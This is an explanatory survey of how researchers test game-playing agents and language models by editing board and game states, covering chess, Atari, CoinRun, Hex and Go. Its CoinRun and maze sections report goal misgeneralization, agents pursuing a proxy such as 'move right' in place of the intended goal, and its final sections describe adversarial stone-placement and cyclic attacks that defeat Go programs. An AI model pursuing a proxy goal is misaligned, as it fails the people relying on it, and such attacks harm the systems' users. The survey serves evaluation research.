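When two actions are equally good, a network could give "left" a probability of 0.90 and "up" 0.05 in one state, and the reverse in another. The log odds of "left" would fall by 5.1, even though the agent would be just as likely to take a shortest route. The researcher can avoid this by adding the probabilities of all the best actions, or by using only states where the solver finds one action clearly better than the rest.

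Solver errors usually shrink the measured effect. If the true effect is a shift of 2 in log odds and the solver gives the wrong direction in 10 percent of positions, the average falls to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Errors are a bigger problem when they affect the two states unequally. Spinnato gave Stockfish five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each edited one, so some of the measured differences may come from the difference in search time rather than the missing pieces.

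An edit can also make a position worse without changing the best move. Losing a pawn in a distant corner, for example, lowers the position's value but may leave the best move as it was. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a 2025 study, required each edited position to have a slightly lower value, as a sign that the original best move was no longer best, but this requirement alone does not rule out edits like the lost pawn.

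A change in the agent's choice is hard to interpret if nobody has checked whether the edit preserves the correct move. The agent could be responding correctly to a new problem, responding to an irrelevant detail, or giving another wrong answer.

A solver also finds good moves, but some hypotheses predict bad ones. In mismatched mazes, the solver chose the side with the pill, while the correct hypothesis predicted that the T-maze agent that followed the floor would choose the other side. In such cases, the researcher has to work out separately which moves the supposed rule would produce and choose states where they differ from the solver's.

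### Removing a piece

The simplest way to measure how much a piece matters is to remove it from the board. Stockfish has a command that does this for every piece except the kings. According to its source code, it evaluates the position with its neural network, removes one piece, evaluates again without searching ahead, and prints the difference as the piece's value. Positive values favour White.

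Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the programmer's note that introduced this display, along with a sample position. The network rates that position at +1.54 pawns for White, but the values of the 23 pieces add up to about +16. Each value measures the effect of removing one piece while all the others stay. Because pieces depend on one another, the values aren't separate contributions to the total.

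Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, as if it were helping White. It stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. When the program removes the pawn, White's king is in check with Black to move, which the rules do not allow. The code does not detect this, so the +1.17 partly reflects the network's output for an illegal position.

Removing a piece can change several features at once, even when the resulting position is legal. It changes the material balance, opens lines through the vacated square, leaves other pieces undefended and changes which moves are available. These effects can also work against each other. In the mate position at the start of this section, removing Black's h-pawn reduces Black's material but also prevents immediate mate by opening an escape square. Moving the pawn to h6 instead opens the same square without changing the material.

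Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the part of the response that concerns the chosen move in *Explain Your Move*. In one of their positions, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen and is protected by a knight on a4. White's queen plays no part in this plan, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked it as important.

Puri and colleagues first turn the values Q of the moves into shares that add up to 1:

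P(move) = exp(Q(move)) / sum of exp(Q) over all moves

If removing the queen lowers every Q by the same amount, the shares don't change. If removing the knight lowers mainly the value of the bishop move, that move's share falls, and this fall is Δp. A second quantity, D, measures how much the removal rearranges the shares of the other moves among themselves. The score combines the two:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

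score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

With Δp = 0.5, the score is 0.67 if the other moves keep their relative shares (D = 0) and 0.33 if D = 3. The second step is meant to exclude pieces such as a black pawn on c6, whose removal mainly makes a different bishop move more attractive.

To test the scores, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. The scores ranked marked pieces above unmarked ones with an accuracy of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the method picks out pieces that experts consider important, but it doesn't show which property of a piece the engine uses. The knight on a4 gets a high score because removing it hurts the bishop move, but the score doesn't show whether the knight protects the bishop or helps that move in some other way. Moving the knight to another square from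 which it still protects b6 would help to separate these explanations.

The same puzzles could also provide controls. If an important knight and an unimportant one are both on the board, removing either one changes the material by the same amount. Puri and colleagues removed pieces that the experts had left unmarked, but they checked whether the scores still agreed with the experts, not how much the probability of the move had changed.

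The three methods also deal differently with illegal positions:

| Method | What it measures | When removal makes the position illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's display | Change in the network's evaluation | Evaluates it anyway |
| Puri and colleagues | Change in the chosen move's share, reduced if other moves are affected | Does not remove the piece |
| Spinnato | Change in White's chance of winning, averaged over combinations of missing pieces | Gives the other side the move and, if that fails, counts a draw |

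Giving the other side the move is itself a fat-hand edit, since whose turn it is can decide a game. Spinnato's averaging also changes what the result means. In the position with two rooks against a queen, the rook on e3 gets a value of 28 percentage points, but removing it from the actual position lowers White's chance by only 22. The average includes cases such as two bare kings, where adding the rook raises White's chance from 50 to 98 percent. Spinnato warns that these values are not the effect of removing the piece from the position on the board.

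Removing pieces also can't show whether empty squares matter, as Puri and colleagues point out, although an open file can be the whole reason for a move. To test an open file, the researcher has to block it, preferably with a piece already on the board.

### Selecting edits by the agent's response

A researcher who tries many edits will be tempted to keep only the ones that "worked". Suppose 100 edits have no effect on average, but their side effects push the log odds up or down with a standard deviation of 1. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the ten largest upward ones will average about 1.7. If the researcher reported only those ten, they would look like strong evidence for whatever feature the researcher had in mind. Rerunning them would not expose the mistake, because a network with no randomness gives the same output every time.

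Filtering edited positions can also hide an effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) kept an edited position only if the network's overall move probabilities did not change too much. This suited the study, which needed similar pairs of positions for activation patching. But the remaining pairs can't be used to measure how strongly the network usually responds to edits, because the filter removed the strongest responses.

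The safest filters for choosing edits use only the rules, a reference solver and properties of the edit. Jenner and colleagues also filtered with a weaker network, which is less safe but still separate from the network under study. If the researcher has to look at the agent's responses to find a good edit, the final test should use positions that weren't used to choose it.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests activation edits in a chess network. The researchers chose the strength of each edit on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and averaged over 200 random splits. They put 50 random directions through the same procedure, which showed how much choosing the best strength could affect the solve rate without any meaningful concept behind the edit.

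A researcher could use half of the positions to settle on an editing rule, such as "advance the pawn next to the king that opens an escape square", then apply it to every suitable position in the other half. All versions of an original position have to stay in the same half, since otherwise nearly identical boards end up in both. Publishing how many edits were discarded at each stage, and why, also helps readers see whether the rule applies to most positions or only a few.

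## Do agents respond when the feature that should matter is changed?

In a directional test, researchers change a feature and predict which way the agent's behaviour will shift. The T-maze with grass and sand floors was one example. Others have used Atari games, platform games, mazes and Hex, and recent ones have tested language models that play through text. Many of the agents followed a feature that had merely appeared alongside the goal in training. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on what the researchers measured after the edit and what they compared it with.

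### Breakout and Amidar

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, gives researchers little control over what happens in a game. For *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that anyone can pause a game, export its state, change it and resume. To check that the copies matched the originals, they trained agents with three algorithms in both versions of each game. The algorithms reached similar scores in the two versions and ranked in roughly the same order.

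Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test explanations that other researchers had based on saliency maps. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental support. One of those three relied on saliency maps from more games, and the other two on changes to the image rather than to the game state.

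They also sorted possible changes into three classes:

| Class | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player |

A directional test needs an edit that deliberately changes the concept and little else. The scheme has no separate category for such an edit, which would look the same in the table as a fat-hand edit.

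Atrey and colleagues first studied Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and a ball that gets through it can destroy many bricks from above. Commentators had often cited tunnelling as a strategy that agents discover, and saliency maps are bright around tunnels. If that is because the network recognises tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it grew fainter when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the bright area still didn't follow the tunnel. Its brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

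This result concerns saliency and doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues had tested that behaviour directly. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion, and counted the steps until the agent broke the last brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish them about equally fast on the left and right. This agent cleared a column near the centre very quickly and the column to its left a little more slowly, but most other bricks took much longer. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. In the games they watched, the ball went to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

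The same agent coped with most changes to the ball's starting angle. It was tested on 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, including some it had probably never met. (A perfectly horizontal ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle, so that case doesn't test the agent.) The agent could generally follow the ball, but there was no sign that it chose where to send it.

The second case study by Atrey and colleagues came closer to behaviour. In Amidar, the player has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a route and use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score in four ways:

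- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four edits changed the reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, usually because the player died early. The researchers single out the two edits that made the score jump around as harmful to performance. The score display doesn't affect the game itself, so the edits must have changed the agent's behaviour through the network's input. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the saliency maps gave little indication of the harm to performance.

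Total reward can't show whether the agent had memorised a route. To test this, one could display the score from a later point on the usual route and predict that the agent will make the turn it normally makes at that later point.

The third claim was that the network attends more to enemies when they are close. Across 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the saliency of one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.28 with its distance from the player, far too strong to be chance. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy nearer or farther, the correlation was −0.03. Moving the enemies had no reliable effect on saliency for any of the five. This result also concerns only saliency, and an agent could avoid nearby enemies well even if their saliency did not depend on distance.

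To test whether an agent avoids enemies in Amidar, a researcher would have to change how the enemies move as well as where they are. Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies follow a fixed list of positions, so an enemy that has been moved jumps to the next position on the list. To make the edit last, they replaced the list with rules that work from the enemy's current position, such as chasing the player when the player is in view.

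### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured an agent's behaviour in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places instead, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

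The agent's success rate would have been misleading without a baseline. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent because the coin often lies on the way. An agent that looked for the coin could have beaten the baseline by up to 44.5 percentage points, but this one beat it by 3.6. Even that advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible.

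The moved-coin test rules out "go to the coin" as a full explanation, but leaves at least two others. The agent might be running to the right or heading for the wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so the policy follows the rule "move right".

The value output was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and fell after the agent had passed through it. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the value. The agent's two outputs therefore depended on different substitutes for the coin.

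The agent became much better at going for the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. The failure seems to depend on the coin and the end of the level coinciding almost perfectly during training.

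### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent. As the region grew, the agents performed better with randomly placed cheese, but location continued to influence them until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later examined the internals of an agent of this kind.

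In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so the agent could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 102 cases where the agent could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This suggests that it had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape, but it might instead have found gems easier to notice. Testing the agent with a red gem and a red line would help to settle this, because a preference based on colour should disappear.

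The third environment had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests brought reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe this pattern and show that the reward fell, but they don't report how often the pattern occurred.

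*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a follow-up, explains which levels can reveal whether an agent values keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent behaves much like one that only wants chests, since both need every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect extra ones. This classification of levels is approximate because it ignores whether the agent can reach each object. It also compares groups of levels rather than pairs. A minimal pair could be a level with three keys and three chests, and the same level with a fourth key added off the shortest route. Only an agent that values keys for their own sake should collect the fourth key.

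### A wrong goal or plain confusion?

In these tests, the agents did badly but still played skilfully. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. They propose a formal test that compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent was pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
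- p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent was a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule, averaged over the possible rules.

Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

They checked this on paths they had generated in a 20 × 20 grid. Some paths led directly to the goal's former location. For these, −log p was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the paths are about e^15.9, or 8 million, times more probable if something was pursuing a goal. Other paths wandered at random, except that they followed the old route whenever they crossed it. For these, −log p was 72 under the first explanation and 69 under the second, which favours the second by a factor of about 20.

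The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger games, and someone has to decide in advance which goals are possible. The judgement that the CoinRun agent was still capable is based on how it played, such as whether it dodged the monsters on its way past the coin.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Atari's Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues suspected that agents use the paddle's height instead of the ball itself.

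Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, test this by changing numbers in the memory of the running game. They first had to find the right number, because Pong stores the vertical position of the opponent's paddle in two places and overwrites one of them at each step, so changing that one has no effect. In their edited version, "Lazy Enemy", the opponent's paddle stays still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The ball is still visible and moves normally, so an agent that relies on the ball should play as well as before, while one that relies on the opponent's paddle should start to miss.

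A Pong score is the points won minus the points lost, and it ranges from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Saliency maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agents attend to the right things.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents against the lazy opponent from the start, and these scored 18.1, so the edited game is playable and the algorithm can learn to play it well without the cue. Their human comparison is less convincing. People's scores went from −13.7 to −12.2, so the edit didn't hurt them, but they were already close to the −20.1 of random play and had little room to fall. After the edit, the PPO agents scored about the same as the people.

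Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with agents from six algorithms, which had trained for 200 million frames instead of 10 million:

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

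The scores of five of the six agents collapsed, so longer training did not remove the problem. IMPALA's score barely changed, and the margins of error of its two scores overlap. IMPALA uses a more complex network than the others, but it also learns differently, so we can't tell from this comparison why its score held up.

The group had earlier found the same failure when they hid the opponent. Getting the same result from two different edits strengthens the finding, but neither edit shows whether the agents misread the ball's height or just play worse against an unusual opponent. A more exact test would hold the opponent's paddle a fixed distance above the ball. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle should then place its own paddle too high, by a similar distance each time. A control edit could freeze the opponent's paddle only while the ball is moving away from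 the agent.

### Easier games, lower scores

Pong was one of 17 games in the 2025 study. Blüml and colleagues argue that researchers should edit games to make them easier, because a lower score in a harder game may only reflect the difficulty. To check that their versions were easier, they recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game, then played it and then an edited version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze.

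The agents' scores fell in most of the edited games. Blüml and colleagues measure this as a share of the agent's original advantage over random play:

change = [(edited score − random score in edited game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / |original score − random score in original game|

In the 2024 Pong experiment, the PPO agents' advantage over random play fell from 36.1 points to 7.5, a loss of 79 percent, assuming that random play scores −20.1 in both versions. By this measure, even IMPALA lost more than half of its advantage in 10 of the 15 games.

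This is good evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but weaker evidence about any particular feature, because most of the edits change several things and we can tell from a total score only that something went wrong. In Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey and earns points on the way by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. When one edit removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, and no other algorithm scored above 81.

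The agents may have learned to punch monkeys rather than rescue the joey, but the edit also removed the points they knew how to earn. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained from the start without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, while people averaged 12,200. So the algorithm may never discover the climb unless there are other points to collect along the way. Recording where the kangaroo goes, with and without the monkeys, would be more informative than the score.

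Freeway shows how much the choice of edit can matter. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and two of the edits stop all the cars. One of them, labelled "edge", appears to stop them at the edge of the screen:

| Algorithm | Original | Cars stopped, "edge" version | Cars stopped, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| MDQN | 34 | 40 | 0.4 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |

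A researcher who tried only the last version would probably have concluded that C51 can't cope with stationary cars, and one who tried only the "edge" version would have concluded the same about IMPALA. Perhaps some agents learned to wait for a car in their way to pass, and so would wait forever behind a parked one. One could test this by stopping a single car at different distances from the chicken and recording whether the chicken steps forward.

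### Constructed boards in Hex

In board games, researchers can build a whole position around the feature they want to test. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for an agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. It works like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They tested nine concepts that human players learn, of which the simplest is the bridge:

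```
    X
  a   b
    X
```

The two X stones belong to Black, and each touches both of the empty cells, a and b. If White takes either cell, Black can connect the stones by taking the other.

Lovering and colleagues generated 100 boards for each concept, placing the pattern at a random position and connecting it to Black's two edges. They gave White a chain that would win if it broke through the pattern, and added random stones to make the position valid. White attacks, and Black loses unless it replies correctly. By the end of training, the agent could win with all the concepts that involve making connections.

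The agent did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whatever colour fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the agent did so in 25 percent of the tests. It may fail to recognise dead cells, or it may recognise them but have no reason to avoid them, because a wasted move doesn't affect the result when the game is already decided.

Lovering and colleagues write that success in these tests is "necessary but alone insufficient" to show that the agent has the concept. One reason they give is that White is about to win on every board. An agent could therefore pass by blocking any chain about to connect White's edges, without recognising a bridge.

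A constructed board, unlike a minimal pair, has no matching board without the feature. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent finds the right move when the concept is present along with everything else on the board, whereas a minimal pair would show how much the move depends on one part of the board. Lovering and colleagues created boards without the concept by scattering the pattern's stones, but they used these to train probes, not in the behavioural tests. They also state that they did not run a counterfactual study.

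Each of their boards could easily be paired with an edited copy. Suppose White has just played at a, and a researcher moves one distant white stone so that White's chain no longer reaches the edge. The stone counts stay the same, so it is still Black's turn, and b still joins Black's stones and wins. An agent that was only blocking White should now be less likely to play b, while one that was connecting its own stones should still prefer b. The edit would distinguish blocking from connecting, but an agent that just looks for a winning move would also keep playing b. To test for the bridge itself, the researcher would have to leave Black's chain incomplete somewhere else, so that defending the bridge no longer wins at once.

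### Language models as players

Recent studies have applied such edits to language models, which receive the position as text. The most informative is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, must reach a goal square in small grid mazes. The model sees the entire grid and chooses one step at a time.

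In one maze, a locked door blocks the way and the agent needs a key. The agent picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless. An agent that picks up the key only to open the door should now ignore it, and the pickup rate fell to 17 percent. This is strong evidence that the agent takes the door into account.

The remaining 17 percent suggests some attraction to the key itself. Of the agent's steps that were not on a shortest route, 75 percent were towards the key. However, these made up fewer than 3 percent of all its steps, and some would lead towards the key by chance.

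A second experiment used 100 matched pairs of runs in mazes with two equally short routes to the goal. In each pair, one maze had a useless key on one route and the other had no key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of the runs that had one. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to a bias towards the key, but the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance.

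The pickup rate is better evidence, but it needs a different comparison from the one Arghal and colleagues report. An agent with no preference between the routes would pass the key about half the time, but this agent may well have a preference, such as going right whenever both directions are equally good. To check, one could count how often it crosses the same square in the matched mazes without a key. Subtracting that rate from the 67.3 percent pickup rate would give the effect of the key. Arghal and colleagues also report that the agent's paths with and without the key overlapped by only 66 percent on average, but the model's steps are partly random, so two runs through the same maze would differ as well.

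*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) took 25 chess puzzles and moved one king or pawn in each, keeping the position legal. The language model's chosen move changed in 96 percent of the edited positions. A player who picked at random from 30 legal moves would change its choice about 97 percent of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model responds to the feature that should matter. The study also made no prediction about what the new move should be. Showing that the model responds correctly would require finding the best move in each edited position and checking whether the model switches to it.

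In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ask six language models to evaluate 500 pairs of chess positions, in which a single random move leads from the first position to the second. They keep a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations differ by at least 80 centipawns (0.8 of a pawn), so a model's evaluation ought to change in the same direction as Stockfish's. The pairs are not quite minimal, because making a move also passes the turn to the other player. The threshold is also low compared with the models' errors. Even the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from Stockfish by about 330 centipawns on average, so a pair near the threshold is weak evidence by itself. A researcher would need many pairs, or much larger differences between the positions, to see whether the model follows the change.

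## What do edits that should change nothing reveal?

Hu and colleagues tested language models on chess positions one move apart and needed Stockfish to determine how each evaluation should change. An invariance test often doesn't need a reference solver, because it changes something that should not matter, so the prediction is that the agent will treat the two states alike.

Suppose a network gives White a 70 percent chance of winning a complicated chess position. Few people could say whether that is right, but we can flip the board top to bottom, swap the colours of all the pieces and give Black the move. Black is now in exactly the situation White was in, so the network should give Black a 70 percent chance. If it gives Black 40 percent, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, although we can't tell which.

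Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement learning agents, writes it as

r_i(x, y) ⟹ r_o(P(x), P(y))

where P is the program, x and y are inputs, r_i is a relation between the inputs, and r_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The outputs need not be equal. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If its answer for n is r, its answer for n + 1 should be r · (n + 1), and one can check this without knowing either factorial. Likewise, an agent that goes left in a maze should go right in the maze's mirror image.

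Passing a test in which the edits should change nothing proves little by itself. A network that rates every position at 50 percent passes the colour-swap test, so the researcher also needs a directional test to check whether the network responds to features that should matter.

### Symmetries that follow from the rules

The colour swap is exact as long as castling rights and any right to capture en passant swap too. Mirroring a chess position left to right is exact only if neither side can still castle, because the king doesn't start in the middle of the row. Rotating the board by 180 degrees also requires that there be no pawns, since pawns move in only one direction. In Go, all eight ways of rotating and reflecting the board preserve the rules. The reflected Breakout screen from Atrey and colleagues is a similar example in a video game.

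In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran four such checks on the chess program Leela. Leela searched 400 positions before each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Edit that should preserve the value | Positions tested | Evaluation changes by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
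|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 artificial ones | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 from master games | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 from master games | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the colours | 400,000 from master games | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

A forced move leaves the player no choice, so playing it can't change the expected result. Only the agent's evaluation should stay the same, because the opponent then has a different set of moves to choose from. Playing a move the agent recommends should also leave its evaluation about the same, though it may shift slightly as the game gets nearer its end. This looser check still exposed some serious errors. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White force mate, and after it was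 played, Leela's estimate fell to zero.

The rows of the table are not directly comparable. For the boards without pawns, Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among seven transformed versions, so each board had more chances to fail. The low failure rate for colour swaps is probably due in part to Leela's input, which always shows the board from the side of the player to move. The network therefore receives almost the same numbers for both positions, and most of the consistency may come from how the program prepares the input rather than from anything the network learned.

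Failures also became rarer with more search. When Leela evaluated a single position without looking ahead, its estimate changed by more than 0.1 after 32.9 percent of recommended moves. When it searched 3,200 positions, that happened after 0.5 percent. A failure rate therefore describes a network combined with a particular amount of search, and a claim about what the network has learned needs a test without search.

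Language models fail these tests far more often. Hu and colleagues rotated 500 chess positions without pawns by 180 degrees and compared each model's evaluations of the original and rotated versions. The most consistent of the six models gave evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6 percent of the pairs. In 223 pairs, the original position still allowed castling, so those pairs were not exactly equivalent, but Stockfish rated the two versions within 80 centipawns of each other in every pair.

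In total, the six models gave no evaluation for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 of those cases, the model wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. These errors suggest that the models were misreading the text that described the board, so we can learn little from their answers about how they evaluate a position they have read correctly.

### Adding stones that should not matter

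Go players often agree that a stone is pointless, although the rules don't define pointless stones. For example, a stone deep inside territory that one side has securely surrounded usually changes nothing. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built an invariance test on such stones in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They used a stronger player, which they call the examiner, to judge whether the edited position was still equivalent to the original.

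Each position is written as a list of moves, and each edit adds two more at the end. In the one-stone version, one of these moves is a pass, so the board gains one stone and the same player is still to move. In the two-stone version, the board gains one black stone and one white stone.

The examiner was the Go program KataGo with 800 search simulations per position. Let V(s) be its estimate of the chance that the player to move wins from the original state s, and let s′ be the edited state. The two count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

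|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

When Lan and colleagues added two stones, they also required each stone to pass this test separately, because a useful black stone could otherwise cancel out a useful white one. Every added stone had to lie in territory that KataGo assigned firmly to one side.

The examiner could be misled by the added stones too, so it received its best move in the original position as a hint. If t is the state after playing that move in s′, the corrected estimate is

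max(V(s′), 1 − V(t))

Suppose the examiner estimates that the player has a 40 percent chance of winning from s′ because its search misses the old best move. Evaluating that move then gives the opponent a 12 percent chance, which raises the player's estimate to 88 percent. Because this correction takes the higher of the two estimates, it can raise an estimate that is too low but can't lower one that is too high.

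For the program under test, v is its own estimate of the chance of winning. A value error requires that it was nearly right before the edit and badly wrong afterwards:

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

For a policy error, let a and a′ be the program's preferred moves in s and s′, and let Q be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move:

|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

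A different move therefore counts as an error only if it lowers the probability of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Lan and colleagues also required that the original move, a, would still be good after the edit and that the new move, a′, would already have been bad before it. This makes the error easier for a person to confirm.

They searched for errors in 99 games by strong programs and professional players. These are the results for four Go programs' networks without search, when the attack could add up to two stones:

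| Network | Games with a value error | Network evaluations per game | Games with a policy error | Network evaluations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 | 97% | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 | 96% | 16,495 |

Search reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a test of only 19 games, KataGo with 50 simulations per move made a value error in 11 games (58 percent) and a policy error in 13 (68 percent). The paper's abstract applies the 58 percent figure to losing moves, but its detailed results apply it to value errors.

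In one position, Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations played at E11 instead, saving four black stones and letting the white group escape.

Three amateur players checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They also compared the program's moves before and after the edit. They could confirm every losing move the network made without search, but only 70 percent of those it made with search, because those mistakes were subtler.

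But the edit also changes the move history, which Go networks usually receive along with the board. The latest move is now a pointless stone instead of the opponent's real one. In the example above, KataGo's network finds E1 even without search if White's move at E3 is recorded as the last one. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy of KataGo's network over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of one-stone policy attacks fell from 84 to 58 percent, and that of two-stone attacks from 100 to 89 percent.

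The last move explains some of the errors, but probably not all. A cleaner test would insert the extra stones early enough in the record to keep every recent move the same, then check that the stones are still meaningless in the final position.

### Later attacks on Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found weaknesses in KataGo without editing the board. They trained programs to beat it in complete games, so every position arose through legal play. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, even when it used enough search to be superhuman, yet they lose to amateurs. Lan and colleagues objected that the winning strategy depended on a scoring rule that counts doomed stones as alive. That objection does not apply to the best-known attack, the cyclic attack, because the opponent captures a ring of KataGo's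 stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was training on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers had already done. The second was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the third was a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three defended programs. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81 percent of games against the defended program, which searched 512 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

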